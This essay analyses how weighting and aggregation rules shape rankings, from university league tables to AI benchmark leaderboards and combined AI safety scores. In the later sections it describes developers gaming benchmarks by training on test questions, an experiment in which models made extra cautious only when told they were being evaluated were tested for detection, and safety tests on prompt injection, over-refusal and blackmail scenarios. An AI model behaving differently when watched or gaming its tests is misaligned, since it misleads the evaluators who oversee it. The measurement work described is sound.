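These studies show what a manipulator could do, but give very little evidence of how often anyone does it. Dong and colleagues assume a dishonest decision-maker. Gertler and colleagues ask whether *U.S. News* was honest or seeking publicity when Harvard slipped from joint first to second in its 2013 ranking, but they don't show that anyone picked weights for that purpose. Most of the other evidence comes from random tables, small invented examples and the same university data. Random tables probably exaggerate the danger, since real criteria often rise and fall together, which makes the weights matter less. The widest ranges also depend on weights that no publisher could defend, such as 100 per cent on a single indicator.

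Strategic weighting would be hard to detect from a published ranking, because honest and dishonest people can arrive at the same weights. Every winner sits at the top of its ranking range, so that position is not evidence of strategic weighting. Better evidence would be a record of weights that the publisher tried and discarded, or proof that it changed the weights after seeing the scores.

Side effects may discourage some manipulators, as they discouraged the World Bank's managers from one method change that would have helped China. On the published scores, the weights that lift the seventh university to second also push the university previously in second place down to fifth, and that university could reasonably ask why the formula had changed.

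## AI model leaderboards, 2018 to 2026

AI models are ranked much as universities are. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method of scoring them, and a leaderboard ranks models by their results. When a benchmark has several tasks, each model is an alternative, each task is a criterion, and somebody has to choose the aggregation rule. GLUE, a suite of language tests from 2018, took the plain average of a model's task scores. Its successor, SuperGLUE, did the same, as did MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average is still common, although critics object that a few unusual tasks can dominate it and that a point on one task may not be worth a point on another.

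### From averages to win rates and back

An average makes little sense when tasks are scored in different ways. HELM, which Stanford University released in November 2022, had this problem. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM to make language models more transparent. Liang, Mai and colleagues recall in *HELM Lite* (2023) that the aim was to test every model they had access to on a wide range of tasks, and to measure fairness, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy.

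HELM therefore ranked models by mean win rate, the share of competitors that a model matches or beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. With $n$ models and $m$ tasks,

$$W(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\text{number of competitors that } x \text{ matches or beats on task } j}{n-1}$$

The units of the scores don't affect the ranking, because only the models' order on each task counts. If there are no ties, the ranking is the same as under the Borda count, which awards points by rank. MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numbers for searching, uses the Borda count directly.

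In 2025 Stanford went back to mean scores for a newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. Gordienko and colleagues report two reasons. A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are on the list, and it can change a lot when scores change only a little. If ten models all score between 0.80 and 0.81 on one of ten tasks, a model that improves on that task from 0.800 to 0.811 goes from last place to first. Its mean win rate rises by 0.1, but its mean score rises by only about 0.001.

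Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores. With the change from mean win rate to mean scores, evaluators must again decide how to put different kinds of score on a common scale. HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### What an extra model can do

The first of Stanford's reasons is rank reversal under another name. Here are two models, P and Q, before and after two weaker ones join them:

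| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Win rate, P and Q only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.733** | **0.67** | 0.67 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.707 | 0.33 | **0.78** |
| R | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.643 | – | 0.44 |
| S | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.600 | – | 0.11 |

Q beats R and S on every task, so neither could deserve first place. But on task 3 both rank between Q and P, which puts P two places further behind Q on the only task where Q beats it. Q's developer could produce the same result deliberately by entering two smaller versions of Q. Under the mean score, P stays ahead of Q no matter which other models are entered.

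*Beyond Arrow*, the source of the three-model circle in formal logic, also shows that adding a model to a leaderboard can reverse the order of models already on it. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models with complete data from HELM's results on high-school world history and ranked them by their average place on accuracy, time and output length. Claude-3-Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude-3-Opus therefore dropped one place on time while GPT-3.5 kept its place. Overall, Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

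They found flips like this in 44 of the 57 subjects. One newcomer can change the gap between two models' average places by at most one, so the models that swapped must already have been close, as models near the top of a leaderboard often are. Deciding each pair by majority would prevent the flips, because the result would depend only on those two models, but majority voting produced circles in 51 of the same 57 subjects.

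Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt argued in 2024 that a benchmark must trade diversity against stability. A diverse benchmark has tasks that order the models differently, and a stable one keeps its ranking when an irrelevant change occurs, such as adding a weak model. In the example above, if P had beaten Q on all three tasks, no newcomer could have put Q ahead under mean win rate, because P would also beat every model that Q beats. R and S could change the order of P and Q only because task 3 ranked those two differently from the other tasks. A publisher can therefore make a ranking more stable by choosing tasks that order the models similarly, but each extra task then adds less information.

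The HELM data show the same pattern for criteria. When Gordienko and colleagues combined three measures of accuracy, majority voting gave a consistent ranking every time. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it gave one in 81 per cent of cases.

### When majority voting works

*Beyond Arrow* identifies three patterns in the data. If any one of them holds, majority voting is guaranteed to produce a proper ranking. Adding a new model will also leave the order of the others unchanged, as long as the pattern still holds with it included.

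The first is the single-peaked pattern from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, in which the models can be arranged in a line and each criterion has one best point on it. With an odd number of criteria, we can find the winner by marking each criterion's top model on the line and taking the middle mark. More than half of the criteria have their top model at that mark or to its right, so they rank the model there above any model to its left, and the same holds in the other direction. On questions about human ageing, for example, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gave the shortest output. The model with the shortest output is in the middle of the line and beats each of the others on two of the three criteria.

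The second pattern is group separability. Every subset of the models must contain a group that each criterion ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest of that subset. This can happen when some models are both less accurate and slower than the others. This pattern also requires an odd number of criteria. The third pattern is near-agreement, where any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of models.

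Gordienko and colleagues found that at least one of these patterns held in all 57 subjects for 46.5 per cent of the combinations of models and criteria they tried. The single-peaked pattern held in all subjects for 411 of 415 combinations when every criterion measured accuracy, but for only 1,015 of 3,071 when at least one measured efficiency. Criteria that add a new consideration are therefore the most likely to break these patterns. Most of the sets contained only three to five models, and larger sets fitted the patterns less often, so the patterns would probably hold less often on a public leaderboard with dozens of entries.

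The patterns are sufficient but not necessary for majority voting to give a full ranking. If none holds, Gordienko and colleagues advise checking directly whether the vote gives one. If it doesn't, a publisher can look for one model that beats all the others, and failing that, for a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. A shortlist is less satisfying than a winner, but readers can see from it how much the criteria settle. Gordienko and colleagues tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Forty gave a full ranking, another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full list.

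### Training on the test

An AI developer can train a model on the test it will be scored on, and it would be hard for a country or a university to get a similar advantage in its rankings. Many benchmarks publish their questions and answers. If these get into a model's training data, its score rises even if it hasn't become any better at the subject. Outsiders usually can't check for this because the leading developers keep their training data secret.

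*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats training on benchmark questions as bribery in an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Training a model on a task's questions is like paying a voter to move that model up their ballot while leaving the others in the same order. Theorists call this "shift bribery", and had already studied how hard it is to find the cheapest set of voters to pay. Gordienko and colleagues prove that choosing which tasks to train on is the same problem for any rule that uses only the order of models on each task and under which moving up on a task never hurts a model. Finding the smallest set of tasks that would put a model first is therefore NP-hard under mean win rate.

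As with the college rankings, that is weak protection, because a cheat needs to solve the problem for only one table of results. Gordienko and colleagues used standard optimisation software to find the exact minimum number of tasks for every model on two real leaderboards, one of which had 4,507 models. A cheat without such software can use a fast method that never picks more than one and a half times the minimum number of tasks, plus one. The cheat doesn't need the minimum, since any set of tasks that produces the desired result is enough.

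Under the plain average, the problem isn't hard at all. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between a model's average and the leader's, $m$ the number of tasks, and $G_{(1)}\ge G_{(2)}\ge\dots$ the most that the model could gain on each task, in decreasing order. The number of tasks it needs is the smallest $k$ for which

$$G_{(1)}+G_{(2)}+\dots+G_{(k)}\;\ge\; m\,\Delta$$

Suppose a model's average score on a 50-task benchmark is 0.02 below a rival's. It needs 50 × 0.02 = 1 more point in total to draw level. If it scores 0.5 on each of its two worst tasks, raising both scores to 1 closes the gap without any change on the other 48.

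The other rules ask for something different. Under the median, the model must bring about half of its task scores up to the best rival's median. Under pairwise majority, it must match or beat every rival on at least half of the tasks. Gordienko and colleagues worked out the minimum for each model in turn, using HELM's results for 22 models on MMLU and the results of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The second set of results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These are the medians over all models:

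| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate resists gaming so well because cheating on a task can put a model only slightly ahead of a leader that already beats most competitors there. If the leader scores 0.8 on each of 50 tasks and a middling model scores 0.6, the middling model can match the leader's average score by cheating its way to a perfect score on 25 tasks. Each perfect score puts it 0.2 ahead, which cancels a deficit of 0.2 on another task. Under mean win rate, if the leader beats 95 per cent of its competitors on each task and the middling model beats half, first place on a task puts the middling model only 5 points ahead, against a deficit of 45 points on each task where it doesn't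 cheat. It would have to cheat on about 45 of the 50 tasks to catch up.

Strong models are a greater concern than typical ones, because somebody who wants to be first will usually start from near the top. The rules differ less in absolute terms for these models. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer was enough for first place for three of the 22 models under the mean score and for one under mean win rate. These figures include the model already in first place, so two challengers could have won this way under the mean and none under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding figures were 44 of the 4,507 models under the mean, 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority was therefore the safest rule against strong challengers on that benchmark by a small margin, although it did no better than the median score for a typical model.

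The calculations assume that training on a task gives a model a perfect score on it, never lowers its other scores and leaves every competitor unchanged. In practice, leaked questions may help only partly, and training on them can make a model worse at other tasks, so a real cheat might need more tasks than the table shows.

The number of tasks a developer must cheat on measures the difficulty of cheating only if each additional task adds effort or risk of detection. Anyone who downloads MMLU gets all 57 subjects at once, and a developer willing to train on 16 of them may find it hardly more trouble to train on 45. The advantage of mean win rate is more convincing for a suite whose tasks come from different sources or whose publisher keeps some of them secret.

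After Stanford stopped using mean win rate, adding a weak model could no longer change the order of the others, but it became easier to reach first place by training on a few tasks. Gordienko and colleagues argue that publishers should make resistance to this kind of training one of their main criteria in designing a benchmark.

### Picking the best of several attempts

Visitors to Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and the site turns the votes into ratings. There are no fixed answers to leak, but a developer can still game a rating of this kind by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best performer. Gordienko and colleagues call *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, a "detailed empirical account of systematic gaming" of the site's ratings. The Arena's operators have disputed the study's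 analysis.

Publishing only the highest-rated of several privately tested versions inflates a model's rating even if the developer never trains on leaderboard data, because a rating from a limited number of votes is partly luck. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points too high. A developer who submits one version gets no such advantage. The excess shrinks if the site discards the private votes and rates the published version on new ones. Any real differences between the versions remain, and the developer will have chosen the one that visitors like best, which may not be the most accurate or the safest.

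### Six benchmarks that behave like two

Publishers may also count the same ability twice without noticing. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models. They measured how many independent things the six scores tell us. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation in scores that lies along the $i$-th independent direction (in statistical terms, the $i$-th principal component), their measure is

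$$\text{effective dimensionality}=\frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective number of dimensions in a set of six benchmark scores is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 6 if it spreads equally over six. The leaderboard's value was 1.7, because one direction accounted for 76 per cent of the variation. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had a rank correlation of 0.96. Together they carried a third of the weight, twice as much as any other benchmark, although they measured nearly the same thing.

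The choice of weights affects which model comes first, though it probably matters little for most of the list because the scores overlap so much, as they did in the old Human Development Index. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every possible set equally likely. The equal-weight leader lost first place in 38 per cent of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. The equal-weight leader ranked only 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark.

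The strong overall correlation comes from comparing thousands of models of very different quality. The effective dimensionality was about 2.5 among the strongest models, compared with a low of 1.4 in the tier below them. Leading models tend to have different strengths, and these are the models whose ranking readers care about.

How often the leader changes depends on how far the weights may stray from equality:

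| How the weights vary | Leader changes |
|---|---|
| Close to equal, typically within about 5 percentage points | 12% |
| Moderately | 19% |
| Every set equally likely | 38% |
| Most of the weight often on one or two benchmarks | 63% |

The first row is the fairest guide to an honest publisher's choices, since few people would object to a weight of 20 per cent instead of 17. The number of possible winners is a better guide to what a dishonest publisher could do. The true number may be higher than 23, because random draws can miss winners that the optimisation methods in the previous section would find.

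Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks to average affects the ranking more than their weights do. Dropping MMLU-Pro, the most redundant of the six benchmarks, moved the leader to fourth and shifted 1,477 models by more than 100 places. Rankings based on only four of the benchmarks agree with the full ranking on about 88 to 97 per cent of pairs of models, depending on which four are kept.

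These figures support a narrower conclusion. Dropping a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the comparison is between large and small changes in the weights. Sha and Zhao also use different measures, mainly reporting changes in first place when the weights vary and changes in the whole ranking when the selection of benchmarks varies. The practical advice is still sound, because a reader can see an odd weight and recalculate the total, but the table has no column for a benchmark that the publisher left out.

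Adding benchmarks that disagree has a cost as well. Sha and Zhao prove that if two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, no positive weights can make their total correlate with both of them by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Among 188 mostly well-known models, results on MATH and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, had a correlation of −0.64. At that level, no combined score can have a correlation above about 0.42 with both tests. This limit is approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations and the reported figure is a rank correlation. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87. A combined score can therefore be a reasonable summary of a list that runs from weak models to strong ones but a poor guide for someone choosing between the well-known ones.

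### An index that keeps changing

Hard tests become easy within months, so a ranking that always uses the same benchmarks eventually can't separate the best models. The company Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, one of the most widely reported combined scores of late 2026. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. Some only corrected the grading, but others changed the tests and the weights.

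Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, is a weighted sum of nine evaluations in four categories, each with a quarter of the weight:

| Category | Evaluations and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

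The four categories also had equal weights in January. In June, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of the agents category to 34 per cent and cut that of general knowledge to 18 per cent, to put more emphasis on work that a model carries out over many steps. In October it renamed the agents category and made all four weights equal again. The same revision gave 40 per cent of the total weight to three evaluations that were new to the index, although one of them, HLE-Diamond, replaced the similar Humanity's Last Exam.

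Such changes affect models differently, depending on their strengths. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4's scores under version 5.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, with a total of 26.0. Applying June's weights to the same four scores raises the total to about 27.2, though June's categories contained different tests, so this isn't what the model would have scored then. A difference of about one point can change a model's rank. When version 4.0 appeared in January, the top three models scored 51, 49 and 48, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking.

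There are good reasons for the revisions. Version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered. Such a test barely separates those models, so it deserves a low weight, as safety does when a family is choosing among equally safe cars. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that a minor update in August left the ranking largely unchanged. But the company tests models continually, so it can know a good deal about who will gain from a new method before adopting it, as the staff of *Doing Business* could. Nothing in the version history suggests favouritism, and anyone with the component scores can use the published weights to check how much a revision matters.

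The weights also set exchange rates between measures, which few readers are likely to notice. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, contributes two scores to the index. Accuracy has a weight of 10 per cent, and the absence of hallucinations, or made-up answers, has a weight of 5 per cent. A model whose accuracy rises by one percentage point therefore gets a higher index score even if its hallucination rate rises by almost two points. Artificial Analysis limits this kind of offsetting elsewhere. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine office work, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks any rule about what it must leave alone, however much of the work it has done.

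AA-Briefcase, which sets long business projects, raises the problem of a moving scale. Its results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which each player's number depends on results against the others, so newcomers could shift everybody's score. Artificial Analysis prevents this by freezing a model's rating for the index when it adds the model, and by converting the rating with fixed end points:

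$$\frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points then adds 0.75 points to a model's index score, regardless of which other models are listed. The company says it may change the end points as models improve, which could change that figure even if the stated weight stayed at 15 per cent. As Raschka points out, the rating on the company's own page can also change after the freeze, so a model's current category scores may not add up to its official total.

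The judges for AA-Briefcase are AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which have models in the ranking. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family. For each check, it draws one judge from the panel to grade every model. This spreads any favouritism across the three companies, but other developers don't benefit from it.

A general index has to weight coding against science for readers who may need only one of them. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for single professions, which avoid part of this problem. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often each ability appears in a field's real tasks, using a classification of work activities. In finance and accounting, carrying out multi-step office work gets 30 per cent of the weight and business knowledge gets 25 per cent. Readers can examine and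 dispute this justification. However, some rare tasks are important, since an accountant may seldom have to spot a fraud but must not miss one.

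## Combined scores from AI safety tests, 2024 to 2026

Most capability benchmarks rank models in much the same order, which limits how much the choice of weights can change a combined ranking. Rankings from safety benchmarks are less alike. These benchmarks test for different dangers, and a few reward opposite behaviour, so the publisher of a combined safety score has more influence over how models rank.

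### Weights matter where the tests disagree

Here are three models and their scores on three tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| Y | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Z | 50 | 40 | 80 |

Tests 1 and 2 both rank X first, Y second and Z third, so no positive weights can change the combined ranking. If the publisher combines tests 1 and 3 instead, X wins when test 1 has more than 56 per cent of the weight, Z wins when it has less than 43 per cent, and Y wins in between.

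If the scores on two tests follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of pairs of models that the tests put in opposite orders is

$$\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

By this formula, changing the weights could swap the order of 14 per cent of pairs when the correlation is 0.9, half when it is zero, and 75 per cent when it is −0.7. Many of these pairs would swap only under lopsided weights, so the formula gives an upper limit on how many a manipulator could swap in practice.

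### How far real safety tests agree

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 questions. Item response theory comes from human exams. It gives every question a difficulty $b$ and a number $a$ for how sharply the question separates better candidates from worse ones. A model with ability $\theta$ then gives the response that the benchmark rewards with probability

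$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Among the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in the eight abilities, and three factors explained 77 per cent. On the capability tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a single direction explained 76 per cent of the variance. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods and very different lists of models, but it suggests that safety rankings depend more on the choice of weights than capability rankings do.

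The average correlation between two of the eight benchmarks was only +0.10. If we give $m$ scores the same spread and average them, the mean correlation between the total and its components is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\bar\rho}{m}}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two components. For these eight benchmarks it is 0.46, so the total is a poor guide to most of what goes into it.

Models that score high on some safety benchmarks tend to score low on others. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and their scores have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. AHB, another test of refusing harmful requests, has a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are true. This is harder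 to explain, because a model can refuse harmful requests without being less truthful.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

The conflict between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is easier to explain. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion mark and refuses those above a cut-off. The marks follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful requests but also turns away more harmless ones:

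| Cut-off | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average, one harm test and one harmless test | Average, two harm tests and one harmless test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | **84.1** | 84.1 |
| 0.65 | 91% | 74% | 82.7 | **85.5** |
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 73.9 | 81.8 |

If the publisher adds a second harm test, the developer gets the best average by lowering the cut-off from 1 to 0.65. The model then refuses 26 per cent of harmless requests instead of 16 per cent. By counting the same behaviour twice, the publisher has made needless refusals matter less in the average, though nobody decided that they should.

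A model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can improve on both tests at once. The strong negative correlations suggest that the 134 models differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they make this distinction. OR-Bench-Hard probably exaggerates the conflict between the tests, since its questions are meant to look dangerous and most everyday requests don't.

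Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The mean correlation among the three is (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77)/3, or −0.18. They then reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that it rewarded refusing the harmless requests. The two negative correlations became positive, and the mean rose to +0.78. The new average was also easier to estimate from a small sample of questions. A ranking based on 25 well-chosen questions had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, up from 0.79.

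However, a consistent score isn't necessarily a good one. The reversed total measures how readily a model refuses any request, so a model that refused every request would get full marks. The original total gives that model 67 out of 100, the same as one that refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones. Reversing a criterion amounts to giving it a negative weight, so whether to reverse it depends on what the publisher wants to reward. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to report distinct abilities separately and to justify the weights in any total.

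A model could also raise its score by refusing more often only when it recognises a test. To simulate this, the researchers told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for patterns of answers that were improbable for a model of that ability. When the extra caution applied only to one category of harm or after a trigger phrase, this check detected at least 80 per cent of runs, while wrongly flagging a tenth of genuine models. When it applied to every question, the check detected only 35 per cent, because the model looked like an ordinary strict one. Comparing the results with the model's earlier ones detected 84 per cent of those runs. A model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

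### Twelve models on four agent tests

Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, and their safety tests cover a wider range of failures. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four of these tests. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks ethical, legal or safety rules under pressure to meet a target. These are the results of five of the models, on scales where 0 is the safest and 1 the least safe:

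| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Of all the models tested, Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. With equal weights on all four tests, its total is much worse than Claude Opus 4.6's. If AgentDojo gets more than 41 per cent of the weight and the other three tests share the rest equally, Grok has the better total.

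To measure agreement across all four tests, Li and colleagues used Kendall's $W$. We rank the $n$ models on each of $m$ tests and add up each model's ranks. If $R_i$ is the total for model $i$ and $\bar R$ the average total, then

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

$W$ ranges from 0, when the tests' rankings cancel out and the totals are equal, to 1, when every test gives the same order and the totals are as far apart as possible. For the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a $W$ of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, which means that random rankings would agree at least this well 94 per cent of the time.

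Four random rankings, one per test, give a $W$ of 0.25 on average, so a $W$ of 0.10 suggests that the tests' rankings are slightly opposed. It corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.2 between pairs of tests. The published scores give a higher $W$, about 0.19 with the standard correction for ties, but that is also below the random average.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the tests hardly separate the models. Ten of the eleven scored 0.00 on InjecAgent, so its results can't be used to check the order on any other test, except for Grok's place. On AgentDojo, three models had the worst possible score of 1.00. Li and colleagues argue that this reflects real vulnerability rather than a limit of the test, since models' scores were similar across its different settings. They may be right, but the scores still don't show which of the three is the most vulnerable. On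 AgentHarm, eight of the eleven scored between 0.04 and 0.12 on 50 tasks, a difference of about four tasks, so their order could be due to chance.

The study also covered only eleven models, so to be statistically significant $W$ would have had to reach about 0.46, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.28. The study could therefore have missed modest agreement among the tests. The wide differences, such as Grok's, are too large to be chance, and they show that the choice of test can determine whether a model ranks as the safest or the least safe on the list.

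### Using one safety score in place of another

Correlations between safety benchmarks can be misleading when few models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether a developer choosing a model could substitute one agent-safety benchmark for another. They compared AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether they are unsafe. Across seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores appeared to move in opposite directions, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least +0.5 or at most −0.5.

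The three benchmarks still put the 18 models in different orders. On the published scores, four sets of weights give these overall ranks:

| Weights for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm | o3-mini | Nova-Lite | GPT-4.1-nano | Claude-3-Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 20, 60, 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 20, 20, 60 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 3 |

Claude-3-Haiku can finish 3rd or 13th depending on how the scores are combined, but the top two places never change. OpenAI's o3-mini does well on all three benchmarks and dominates nine of the other 17 models, so weak agreement among benchmarks doesn't by itself mean that someone can choose the winner by changing the scoring method.

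o3-mini's lead is less secure when the R-Judge score is calculated differently. The table uses specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judges harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of that share and the share of unsafe records the model catches. With balanced accuracy and equal weights, Nova-Lite overtakes o3-mini by 0.81 to 0.80.

R-Judge's own headline score is a third measure, F1. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

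$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Of the 571 records, 52.7 per cent are unsafe. A model that calls every record unsafe therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. o3-mini, the best model at recognising harmless records, scored only 0.70. F1 is an aggregation rule within a single benchmark, and it rewards treating everything as unsafe, much as the average of the three refusal tests does.

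The scores agree better when two tests measure nearly the same thing. Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The correlation was +0.72 after Wang and colleagues allowed for differences in general knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation supports AgentHarm as a test of that behaviour but not as a measure of safety in general.

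### Safetywashing

Wang and colleagues allowed for general knowledge because of a concern that goes back to *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues. The paper showed that apparent progress in safety can correlate with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as an improvement in its safety.

Wang and colleagues tested how closely several safety measures follow MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the last four rows of this table, general knowledge means the two tests combined:

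| Safety measure | Compared with | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, F1 | MMLU | 20 | +0.76 |
| R-Judge, specificity | MMLU | 20 | +0.16 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | General knowledge | 21 | −0.44 |
| The same, with newer models added | General knowledge | 40 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | General knowledge | 21 | +0.08 |
| The same, with newer models added | General knowledge | 41 | +0.34 |

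Some measures correlate strongly with knowledge, while others show no correlation or even a negative one. A combined score that gives R-Judge's F1 a large weight therefore partly ranks models by what they know, unlike one that favours the blackmail scenarios. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models, but the figures changed when newer models were added, possibly by chance.

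A model can also look safe because it is incapable. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that came second to last on GPQA, got the highest of the 18 AgentHarm scores. But o3-mini, which had the highest GPQA score, also did well on AgentHarm. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they reviewed report safety but not usefulness, and that only one explicitly measures needless refusals. On the other benchmarks, a developer might get a better score by making an agent worse at its job.

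InjecAgent shows that a safety score can depend heavily on how invalid answers are counted. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer in only 116 of 300 cases. Its safety score is 32 per cent if we count only those cases, 12 per cent if we treat every invalid answer as a successful attack, and 74 per cent if we treat every one as safe. Less capable models gave more invalid answers, so treating those answers as safe would raise their scores for failing to answer properly.

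### One figure or seventeen

A single score helps buyers, who have to choose one model and few of whom have time to study every test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that safety results already influence leaderboards, release decisions and marketing. A single score also makes it easier to compare developers, who publish most of the available safety data themselves, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

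The security company Gray Swan launched an independent alternative in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, and its front page shows separate results with no overall score. For three models released in November, the order is the same on each of these benchmarks:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
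| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

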